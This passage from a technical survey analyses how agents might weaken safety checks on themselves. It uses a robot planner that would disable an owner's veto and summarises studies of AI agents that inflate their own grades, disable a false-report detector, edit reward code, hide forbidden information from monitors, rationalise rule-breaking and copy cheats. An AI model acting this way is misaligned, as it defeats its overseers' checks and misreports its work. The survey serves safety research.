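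If credit goes mainly to events just before the surprise, the reward signal also comes slightly too late to receive much of it. Another consideration, which Byrnes calls "finders keepers", applies if the robot already expects 10 for a delivery, gets 10, and later discovers that a number in a log records its reward. Its prediction was correct, so learning has no error to fix, and the number in the log gains no value. Learning might also favour simple sensory cues over abstract ideas, although Byrnes is unsure how this works.

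These reasons suggest that the drive will be weak, but they don't rule out a strong one. Byrnes suggests that developers could fix the value of the concept of reward at neutral if they had tools to locate it in an agent's world model. He still advises against controlling a robot with a physical reward button, because the robot "might or might not" want to take the button for itself.

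## When the world model is a check on a separate planner

So far, the delivery robot's world model and critic have mostly guided its own planner. In that role, a false prediction leads the planner to results that conflict with its goals, so current-model evaluation rejects changes that would damage the model. But a world model can also check the plans of a separate planner with different goals, and that planner may lose nothing if the check becomes less accurate.

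The planner in the earlier example counts only deliveries because the robot's owner pays for any collapse. It scores the short route B at 8 and the safe route S at 6. The owner has installed a separate predictor that vetoes plans with a collapse risk above 0.05. The predictor blocks B, so the robot takes S.

If the planner could disable the veto, it would evaluate the change as follows:

1. With the veto in place, the best permitted plan is S, worth 6.
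2. Without the veto, the robot would take B, and the floor would still collapse one time in five.
3. The planner's present critic scores that future at 8.

Tampering therefore passes current-model evaluation. The planner has an accurate world model and correctly predicts its own later choice, but it gives no weight to the damage that the veto prevents. The tampering lowers the owner's expected value from 6 to -10.

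The planner's values don't have to match the owner's exactly to remove this motive. If the planner counts a collapse as a loss of c, B scores 8 - 0.2c, which is more than 6 only when c is below 10. Other blocked routes may be less risky than B and so score higher. A route with a risk of just over 0.05 scores about 9.5 - 0.05c, so the planner has to count a collapse as a loss of at least 70 to agree with every veto.

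A planner can also benefit from the predictor's mistakes without changing the predictor. On the untested path by the wall, the predictor estimates a risk of 0.01, but the true risk is 0.3. If the planner counts only deliveries and uses the true risk, it scores this path at 0.7 × 10 = 7 and ranks it above S. The plan passes the predictor's check, although it is worth -20 to the owner.

### Guaranteed safe AI

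Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a family of designs based on such a check. A world model predicts what the AI system's outputs would do. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable, such as a collapse risk of at most 0.05. A verifier then proves that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification, or calculates a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

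The proposal lets developers train the planner in any way. The planner can be an opaque neural network with unknown goals, because the verifier has to approve its outputs before they affect the world. Safety therefore depends heavily on the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank a learned black-box simulator near the bottom of their scale, causal models that human experts have fully audited higher, and models formally verified against the laws of physics higher still.

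A plan to disable the veto also needs the verifier's approval. If the verifier evaluates the whole plan, "disable the veto, then take B", it finds a collapse risk of 0.2 and rejects the plan. If it evaluates only the direct effects of disabling the veto, it finds no risk. The verifier therefore needs to predict the planner's later choices, just as a realistic agent predicts its own. The definition of guaranteed safe AI seems to require this, since the world model has to cover all future effects relevant to the specification.

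Dalrymple and colleagues also warn that a measure of harm may work well in ordinary situations but fail once a system optimises against it, so a strong planner may need a very accurate specification. They partly address this by requiring a specification that a system can satisfy completely. Once the robot has a route with a predicted risk of 0.01, it gains nothing from finding one with a predicted risk of 0.0001. But it still looks for the most valuable route that passes, which may be a dangerous one whose risk the world model underestimates.

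Errors in the world model also add up over time. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan verified for n steps should be safe with probability at least

(1 - ε)^n

With ε = 0.001, this is 95 per cent for 50 steps but only 37 per cent for 1,000. Developers can verify the system for a shorter period, then verify it again before it continues. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend watching, while the system runs, for signs that the world model is wrong, and keeping a trustworthy backup ready to take over.

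They discuss protecting the check by building it on simple hardware components that are guaranteed to reveal failure or tampering. Such hardware wouldn't change the planner's objective, but it would make the veto harder to disable unnoticed. Suppose the hardware reveals an attempt with probability d, and the owner then sends the robot home with a score of 0. Trying to disable the veto then scores 8(1 - d) on average, so the planner does better by not trying once d exceeds 0.25.

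A common objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI system can be dangerous only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, in which case sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This shows at most that the planner could have such a model. The people responsible for the check also need a model they can understand and trust, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede that this may conflict with accuracy when the model has to predict human behaviour. They suggest allowing for a set of things each person might do and verifying the plan against all of them. This would make the check safer, but it would probably reject more good plans.

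### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

*Guaranteed safe AI* leaves open how to obtain a trustworthy predictor. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes Scientist AI, which makes predictions without pursuing goals, and suggests using it as a guardrail for AI agents. Yoshua Bengio, who founded the nonprofit LawZero to develop Scientist AI, describes the guardrail in *Introducing LawZero*. The predictor keeps no memory between questions. It estimates whether an agent's proposed action is likely to cause harm. If so, the system rejects the action. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch, and recommends combining the predictor with independent verification.

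*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design in detail. The predictor learns to estimate the probability that a statement is true, given its training data. The data distinguish claims from facts, so "an engineer said the floor is safe" is evidence about the floor but doesn't establish that it is safe. A planner's assurance about its own route should likewise count only as a claim.

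The guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system acts with the odds if it abstains. It blocks the action when

log-odds(harm | act) - log-odds(harm | abstain) > α

If the risk from abstaining is 0.001, setting α to about 3.96 blocks actions with a risk above 0.05. But if the risk from abstaining is 0.01, the same α allows actions with a risk of up to 0.35. Developers who want a fixed limit on risk would have to adjust α to the situation.

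The most distinctive requirement is consequence-invariant training, which uses a fixed set of data and never rewards the predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. The planner therefore can't teach the predictor to approve more plans by acting on those the predictor has already approved. It also rules out the kind of training that lowered the robot's collapse estimate because a lower estimate gave B a higher score.

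Bengio and colleagues use this requirement to argue that training is unlikely to produce a predictor with hidden goals. To cause the kinds of harm they consider, a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that such predictors are extremely rare among all possible ones and that training does not directly favor them. Under assumptions that make both claims precise, they prove that the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is small.

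This result does not cover a planner that looks for the predictor's honest mistakes. Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude both misuse and harm caused by "honest but uncoordinated mistakes". Yet a planner that compares many routes may need only one mistake, such as the low estimate for the path by the wall. An ideal Bayesian predictor would offer some protection, because it would be suitably uncertain about an unfamiliar path. But a trained predictor only approximates that ideal, and the planner may have information that the predictor lacks. The proof also measures harm by what the available data imply rather than by what would happen, so if the data wrongly suggest that the path is safe, the bound doesn't count the collapse.

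Requiring consequence-invariant training may also make mistakes harder to correct. If developers retrained the predictor because a route it had approved collapsed, the results of using one predictor would influence the next. That seems to be the kind of feedback such training is meant to exclude.

### LeCun's fixed costs

Yann LeCun's architecture separates an actor, a world model and a cost module, and it protects part of the agent's evaluation, the intrinsic cost, from change. The intrinsic cost measures the agent's immediate discomfort in the current state or in a state the world model predicts. A trainable critic learns to anticipate later intrinsic costs. In passages Byrnes quotes in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, LeCun wants the intrinsic cost closed to learning and outside modification so that the agent's behaviour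 can't drift. Another module, the configurator, can still modulate this cost to produce different behaviour at different times.

The planner tries to minimise the intrinsic cost, so the cost is not a separate veto. Making it unchangeable prevents the agent from editing it but doesn't make it correct. LeCun suggests including drives such as enjoying human company and finding people's pain unpleasant, but doesn't specify how to compute them. Byrnes tries to fill in the details by imagining that people rate video frames for signs of joy, praise and pain, and that developers train a network on the ratings, freeze it and add it to the intrinsic cost.

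An agent with this network might enjoy watching films of happy people and start making its own. While editing them, it might discover that certain odd textures produce extremely good scores. The network stays frozen, so this is model exploitation. The agent could exploit the trainable critic in the same way, because the critic evaluates new plans using what it learned from old ones.

Byrnes admits he is guessing at how LeCun would build the social drives. He also thinks a solution is possible in principle, since most people have such drives. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, suggests changes to the architecture that might address his objections.

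LeCun's more recent designs search for actions "subject to safety guardrails". If the guardrails are strict limits rather than costs, they play the same role as the owner's veto. A planner whose costs didn't account for collapses would then have an incentive to get the guardrails removed. If the planner and guardrails also used the same world model, an error about the path by the wall would affect both.

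### Learned safety filters for robots

Robotics researchers have already built checks that use learned world models. A latent safety filter can oversee any policy that controls the robot. The world model compresses camera images into a latent state, a list of numbers, and predicts how each action would change it. A classifier gives failures, such as a fallen block, a negative score ℓ. The filter then learns a safety value

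V(z) = min(ℓ(z), max V(z′))

where z is the present state, z′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the available actions. A negative V means that the robot can't avoid failure even if it acts as safely as possible. Because the formula takes a minimum instead of adding up rewards, a fast delivery can't make up for a collapse. If the proposed action leads to a state with too low a value, the filter substitutes an action from a separate safety policy.

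The filter can fail when the world model predicts a safe outcome for a situation missing from its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which an imagined car entered an unfamiliar danger zone and then teleported to safety. The paper's filter uses an ensemble to estimate how much of the world model's uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. It treats an action as a failure if this uncertainty exceeds a calibrated limit.

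In a test with a simulated car, the ordinary filter classified 30 per cent of unsafe states as safe, and adding the uncertainty estimate reduced this to 5 per cent. On 181 difficult starts, the share of safe drives rose from 63 to 82 per cent. Seo and colleagues also replayed 50 action sequences that had made a real robot knock over a Jenga tower. The tower fell in 82 per cent of replays with the ordinary filter and in 8 per cent with the filter that used the uncertainty estimate.

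A simulated robot also had to remove the middle block from a stack of three. One policy learned from rewards and the other from demonstrations. The harder version varied the blocks' size, weight and friction. The table shows how often each policy failed.

| Policy and task | No filter | Ordinary filter | Filter with uncertainty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rewards, standard blocks | 41% | 30% | 20% |
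| Demonstrations, standard blocks | 44% | 51% | 15% |
| Rewards, harder blocks | 52% | 49% | 22% |
| Demonstrations, harder blocks | 58% | 62% | 31% |

In two of the four cases, the ordinary filter was worse than no filter. The new filter reduced failures in all four cases, but the robot also left more tasks unfinished. With demonstrations and standard blocks, the share of unfinished tasks rose from 4 to 28 per cent.

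The uncertainty estimate helps mainly when data are scarce. In the car test, once the training data included 500 random drives, some of which entered unsafe areas, both filters were equally accurate at classifying states.

Seo and colleagues also tested a planner that, much like MOPO, loses reward for uncertain actions. It failed 63 per cent of the time with standard blocks and 95 per cent with harder ones. Adding the new filter reduced these rates to 26 and 36 per cent. A planner can still choose an uncertain action if the reward outweighs the penalty, but the filter overrides the action regardless of the reward.

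None of these policies were trained with the filter in place, so the results don't show how well it would work against a planner that had learned what the filter allows. In the earlier REALab experiments, a tampering detector worked perfectly until an agent was trained against it.

Low uncertainty doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) gave a simulated car a slippery area where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The ensemble's uncertainty stayed low even though its predictions were wrong, and the earlier filters let the car crash. Their filter instead measures the difference between each predicted state and the state inferred from the next camera image. As this error grows, the filter covers a wider range of possible states and uses the worst safety value among them. In their test, it steered the car away in time. But it becomes more cautious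 only after an error appears, so it might not help the delivery robot if the floor behaves normally until it collapses.

Sharing a world model between planner and filter can also make the filter less useful. If the model represents a safe and an unsafe situation by the same latent state, the filter has to treat them alike. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compared shared representations with a separate one for safety. With the separate representation, safe and unsafe situations were confused least often, the filter rejected the fewest safe actions, and the robot reached the most goals.

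### Changing the planner or protecting the check

Designers can give the planner the owner's values, remove its influence over the predictor, or train the predictor only for accuracy. The table shows the effect of each remedy separately on the delivery robot. In the last column, the planner has the correct collapse risk for the path by the wall, 0.3, but the predictor still estimates 0.01.

| Remedy | Reason to disable the veto? | Reason to take the path by the wall? |
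|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, 8 beats 6 | Yes, 7 beats 6 |
| Same values as the owner | No, -10 is less than 6 | No, -20 is less than 6 |
| No influence over the predictor | No, trying has no effect | Yes, 7 beats 6 |
| Predictor trained only for accuracy | Yes, 8 beats 6 | Yes, if the error remains |

Giving the planner the owner's values works best in this example but is the hardest remedy to rely on. Developers often want a check because they don't know whether the planner has the right values. If the planner has the right values and the same world model as the predictor, the veto adds nothing, because the planner already rejects any short route with a risk above 0.04. A separate predictor is still useful when it detects dangers that the planner's model misses.

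Removing the planner's influence over the predictor is a better basis for a check because developers can do it without knowing the planner's goals. They have to protect the predictor's training data as well as its parameters. Uninfluenced reward designs apply a similar principle to the agent's goal. Developers still need to train the predictor for accuracy, because a well-protected predictor can be wrong, but that training doesn't remove the planner's incentive to get rid of the predictor.

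Protecting a predictor can conflict with letting it learn. Cao and Bansal's filter becomes more or less cautious based on errors observed while the robot acts, so the robot's choices affect how strict the filter will be later. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user choose, while the robot is running, a new situation for the filter to avoid, which is useful only if the planner can't make that choice. With a capable planner, it may be safer for people to collect the new data and approve each update. The planner could still affect which errors they see, but it could no longer change the check just by acting.

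## Language-model agents that grade or rewrite themselves

The delivery robot's planner, world model and critic were separate parts, so its designers could prevent one from changing another. Most language-model agents aren't divided this way. A language model is a neural network that predicts text, and an agent built on one acts by writing commands that other programs run. The agent's predictions and judgements are spread across the network's weights, the reasoning it writes before acting, its saved notes, and the code that tests its work.

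An agent can often edit its notes and the test code with the same commands it uses on any other file. It normally can't edit its own weights, which developers change through training.

A few agents have an explicit world model. WebEvolver, a web-browsing agent from 2025, has a language model predict the page each action would lead to, and uses these predictions to choose what to do. It also trains this model on its own browsing, so its choices affect what the model learns.

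Most of the evidence about language models concerns agents that fool an outside grader, which is not model tampering if the agent still judges its own work accurately. The cases closest to changed beliefs involve written reasoning and memory.

### When a model's own grade is its reward

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) tested what happens when a model's grade for its own answer becomes its reward. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. The table shows how the three training conditions differed. Grade inflation is the average grade minus the average true score, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

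| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward? | Grade inflation on summaries |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Control | No | True score | – |
| Honest | Yes | True score | 0.55 |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade | 0.92 |

The Honest and Selfgrade conditions used the same prompts, so only the link from grade to reward could explain the difference in their results. After 500 rounds of training in the Selfgrade condition, Llama's reward for summaries was about 0.95, but its true score was about 0.05. In the Control condition, both were about 0.20.

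The problem was much smaller when answers were clearly right or wrong. Selfgrade inflation on film reviews was about 0.20. In the Honest condition, inflation was close to zero or negative for both reviews and arithmetic.

Mistral kept an arithmetic accuracy of 0.75 while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat the task and the inflated grade as two sources of reward. But correct answers earned no reward in that condition, so a simpler explanation is that Mistral could already do the arithmetic and did not lose the ability during training.

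Their Lemma 1 gives conditions under which manipulating the measurement always pays. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. An action that is always available produces a reward of 1, however badly the task is going, and honest work earns at most r on average, where r is less than 1. An agent that manipulates at every step gets 1/(1 - γ), the highest possible total, just as the hedonistic chess agent does after installing its constant utility function. An agent that works honestly for one step, then does whatever pays best, gets at most r + γ/(1 - γ). Manipulating is therefore better by at least

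1/(1 - γ) - r - γ/(1 - γ) = 1 - r

The discount factor cancels out, so making the agent more patient doesn't help. Manipulation has the largest advantage for an agent that is bad at its task. With r = 0.20, as for Llama's summaries, the agent gains at least 0.8 per step by manipulating, compared with 0.25 when r = 0.75.

This also affects how much checking would be needed. Suppose an outside checker catches an inflated grade with probability d and replaces the reward with 0. Manipulation then earns an average reward of 1 - d per step, so honest work earns more only if d is greater than 1 - r. The checker would have to catch over 80 per cent of inflated grades for the summaries and over 25 per cent for the arithmetic.

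These results show that the models gamed their grading, but not that their beliefs changed. Training made high grades more likely, and a model could learn to write "1" without becoming any worse at recognising a bad summary. The inflated grades in the Honest condition look more like mistaken judgements, because those models had no incentive to exaggerate. Even that is uncertain for summaries, because the true score was ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference text. A good summary that uses different words can score low.

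### A coding agent that rewrites its own program

Instead of choosing a grade, an agent might edit the program that produces it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a coding agent that repeatedly rewrites its own code, including its tools and the way it works through a task. The language model that powers the agent stays fixed. The process starts with one simple agent and repeats these steps:

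1. A fixed program picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent studies logs of its own attempts at coding tasks, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code.
3. The new agent attempts a set of benchmark tasks, with more tasks if it does well.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

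After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, which uses real software repositories. On another benchmark, Polyglot, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. These gains seem to be mostly real, because the best agent from the SWE-bench run also solved 28.9 per cent of Polyglot tasks without having practised on them.

Zhang and colleagues use tests because they consider the original Gödel machine's proofs impossible in practice, since the effect of a new tool depends on how the language model uses it. Testing also let them keep changes that looked bad at first. Scores dropped twice in the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent, and a proof-based machine would have had to prove in advance that those drops would be worthwhile.

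In a separate experiment, the language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote out a command and its supposed result as ordinary text without running the command. One log included a report that six tests had passed, though the tests had never been run. Zhang and colleagues used the same self-rewriting process to look for agents that made up results less often.

To detect the false reports, the agent's program put markers in its log whenever a tool really ran. If the markers appeared in text the model wrote itself, the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent got a score between 0 and 2, averaged over three tasks. One agent scored 1.67 by legitimate means, which included removing invented tool calls from its output.

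Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two rounds of changes. It had replaced the markers with a different kind of record, despite instructions to leave them alone. The detector could no longer find false reports, but the agent had not solved the problem.

It isn't clear that the agent meant to evade the detector. A comment in its code describes the change as a move to a "structured format", and the agent couldn't see the detection functions. An innocent reorganisation that happened to disable the detector would also have received the top score. But Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of cheating was more common when agents could see the detection functions, which suggests that some agents used what they knew about the detector.

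Of these cases, this is the closest to the robot that disables its owner's veto. The agent changed its own code in a way that made an outside check less accurate. But the language model had already produced the false belief that tests had passed. The edit hid that error from the people running the experiment and did not make the agent's predictions worse.

Requiring a proof would not necessarily have prevented this, just as it would not keep an agent out of a delusion box. If the detector's score were the machine's utility function, the machine could prove that removing the markers raised its utility. To block the change, the designers would need a formal definition of a false report that didn't depend on the markers.

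Zhang and colleagues did not let agents change how the archive worked or how the program chose parents. Some other systems have fewer fixed parts. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can also edit the procedure that produces their modifications. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task. Keeping any test out of an agent's reach becomes harder as the agent can edit more of the process.

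### From edited rewards to everyday cheating

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model that learned minor forms of cheating would go on to edit its own reward. They trained a model on a series of tasks it could game, from flattering users about their politics to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward, though they had never trained it to change such code.

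The model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14 per cent. In seven of those trials, it also altered tests that might have revealed the edit. A comparison model trained only to be helpful never edited its reward in 100,000 trials. Training the first model not to cheat on the easier tasks made reward tampering rarer but did not eliminate it.

That study showed that cheating could spread from one kind of task to another. It tested reward tampering rather than world-model tampering, because the edited code calculated the model's reward and played no part in its predictions.

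Current agents cheat far more often, at least in tests designed to tempt them. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines its published rates with others reported in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news article about the tracker.

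| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Much of this cheating doesn't involve a grader. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that the test also counts agents that cross a boundary or reach a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using. The 0.14 per cent rate from 2024 counted only edits to the reward, so it can't be compared directly with these rates.

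METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems during a test seemed mainly to want to learn how the test's scorer worked. Such agents need accurate beliefs about the scorer to fool it, so they have a reason to improve their world models rather than corrupt them.

Measured rates may also be too low. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to search records of cybersecurity tests for actions that broke the rules. AISI treats its results as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases.

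### Approval for one step at a time

Developers can reduce an agent's incentive to weaken a check now and benefit later by training it with *MONA*, which combines a short horizon with an overseer's approval. Its researchers tested the method in the gridworld with the blocked camera and on language models, where the horizon was a single step.

In one experiment, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. An evaluator rewarded test cases for being correct but did not check whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that trivial code could pass, such as tests that all had the same answer. It earned a high reward, but its code did badly on a separate set of thorough tests.

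MONA used the same rewards, but the reward for passing the tests no longer encouraged the model to write easy ones. The model got a lower measured reward than the ordinary model but did better on the thorough tests.

The easy tests resemble a corrupted critic, because they make bad code score well and the model uses them as the standard for its next step. But the model wrote a weak critic from scratch rather than damaging an existing one, and its knowledge of what good code looks like may have been unaffected.

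In a second test, the model rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision using only the rewritten version. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

The ordinary model learned to pass an applicant's nationality to its second step through the tone of the summary. For one Welsh applicant, it described a small gap between income and expenses as a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only the nationality to English, the summary warned that the same narrow margin "needs careful consideration". The monitor found nothing to penalise. Changing the nationality on other applications sharply reduced the ordinary model's performance but did not affect the MONA model's.

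Here the first step alters the information that the second step relies on, much as an agent might write itself a misleading note. But this is not model tampering by the definition used for the robot, because the tone made the second step's decisions match the training answers better. The fault was that it used information the designers had forbidden.

*MONA* uses causal influence diagrams to prove that its training method gives the agent no incentive to control states or rewards beyond the current step. The agent may still have an incentive to mislead the overseer about that step. In the programming test, for example, a model could cheat within one step by writing code that recognises each test case and prints the expected answer.

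In another version of the loan test, the cheating returned when approval depended on outcomes. The researchers based approval for each summary on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading it, and the trained model learned to hide nationality in its summaries in a form the copy could use.

Relying on an overseer's judgement instead limits what the agent can learn. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it, so an agent trained with MONA would have struggled to learn it. The researchers accept that, almost by definition, agents trained with MONA will earn less measured reward than agents trained the ordinary way. They don't recommend it for current systems, where better monitoring may be enough, but see it as preparation for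 systems whose plans people can't evaluate.

### Reasoning toward an answer training has rewarded

Models trained by reinforcement learning can also produce biased reasoning. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) rewarded a small model, Llama 3 8B, for one kind of behaviour, then gave it written principles that required the opposite. They trained one version to comply with harmful requests, then told it to consider the risks of its answers. They trained other versions to prefer safe or risky choices, or immediate or delayed payoffs, then told each to prefer the opposite.

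As training progressed, the models followed the new principles less often and wrote more elaborate excuses for breaking them. One model argued that a racist essay would be good for society because it would make people angry and so raise awareness. Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning, which starts from a desired conclusion and emphasises whatever supports it.

A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated the tested model's reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). In 46 of 50 cases, its rating was within one point of a human rating. Most of the prompts asked the tested model for its preferred answer before it went through the principles, which may have encouraged it to defend that answer. Motivated reasoning usually increased without this format too, but less smoothly.

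The excuses also misled a monitor, another copy of Llama 3 8B that judged whether each response followed the principles. In a growing number of cases, it correctly reported a violation when it saw only the final answer but approved the same answer after reading the reasoning. The larger Gemini model made this mistake in at most 2 of 60 cases. Howe and Carroll point out that companies often use small monitors because they are cheaper and faster.

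The small monitor did better in these cases when it didn't see the reasoning, just as the robot's critic was safer when it saw only predicted outcomes. But hiding the reasoning would be a poor general rule, because the reasoning can also reveal harmful intentions that don't show in the answer.

This is the strongest candidate so far for a model whose judgements have shifted toward what training rewarded. After training changed its weights, the model's written assessments of harm became more favourable to the rewarded behaviour. But the model did not choose this change, and its reasoning may not express what it would otherwise judge to be true. Howe and Carroll note that motivated reasoning can be completely faithful to how a model reached its answer and still mislead a reader.

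Evidence from inside the model could help settle this. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* and the self-grading experiment examined only what models wrote and did, while *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) looks for motivated reasoning in a model's internal activity, both before and after the model writes out its reasoning.

Larger models make excuses too. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules of a cybersecurity test, then made exceptions to them that it treated as acceptable. GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions but carried them out anyway. Only Claude Mythos Preview seems to have changed its judgement, since GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules without arguing that it was allowed to.

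### Memories that change later choices

Memory files provide clearer examples of changed beliefs, because an agent reads them before it makes later decisions. Suppose the delivery robot is built on a language model and crosses the weak floor three times without a collapse. If each crossing has a 0.2 risk of collapse, three safe crossings in a row happen 51 per cent of the time. If the robot then writes "the short route is safe" in its notes, it may later treat the note as fact and score the route at 10.

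A robot that kept count would change its estimate much less after the same experience. If its estimate of 0.2 came from 4 collapses in 20 crossings, three more safe crossings would lower it to 4/23, or about 0.17. The short route would then score about -7.4, and the robot would still avoid it. Current-model evaluation could reject the careless note if the robot treated writing it as an action and predicted its effects. An agent that records every success automatically doesn't evaluate the note before writing it.

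*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested how accumulated memory affects real systems, including a coding agent powered by Qwen3-Coder-480B. After the agent had built up a memory of earlier work, with no change to its weights, it refused harmful instructions 45 per cent less often, and the success rate of attacks rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

The paper also tested several models on new requests after giving them a memory of past successes and failures. The models sometimes took unsafe shortcuts that resembled earlier successes, which none of them did without the memory. The researchers wrote the memories themselves in some of these tests, so the results are better evidence of how agents use a misleading memory than of how often they would create one.

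*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) gives the example of a customer-service agent that issues unnecessary refunds because its memory links refunds with high satisfaction ratings. The agent may be right that refunds raise ratings, but it wrongly treats a high rating as the goal, so the fault is in its critic rather than its predictions. *ANCHOR* (2026) similarly describes the general problem as an agent learning, given its memory, to maximise a substitute for the true reward.

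These agents come closer to model tampering than the ones that only fool a grader, because their later judgements get worse. But they don't choose to make them worse. They save experiences that seem useful, and the harm comes from the conclusions they later draw. In the terms used for the robot, their learning shifts the critic toward inflated scores.

Agents can also learn to cheat from one another's records. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six leading models. The agents worked on tasks with visible tests and could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty, 33 per cent cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent did.

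An agent that sees an accepted cheat learns something true about the grader, so its world model may have improved. But this can't fully explain the cheating, because most agents also copied a cheat marked as rejected. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent still cheated. Seeing the example seems to have influenced them, regardless of what it taught them about their chances of success.

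The effect also lasted after the record was gone. Vaid gave agents a new problem with an empty record. Among those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen only an empty record. Developers who delete a cheat from a shared file may therefore also have to restart the agents that have read it.
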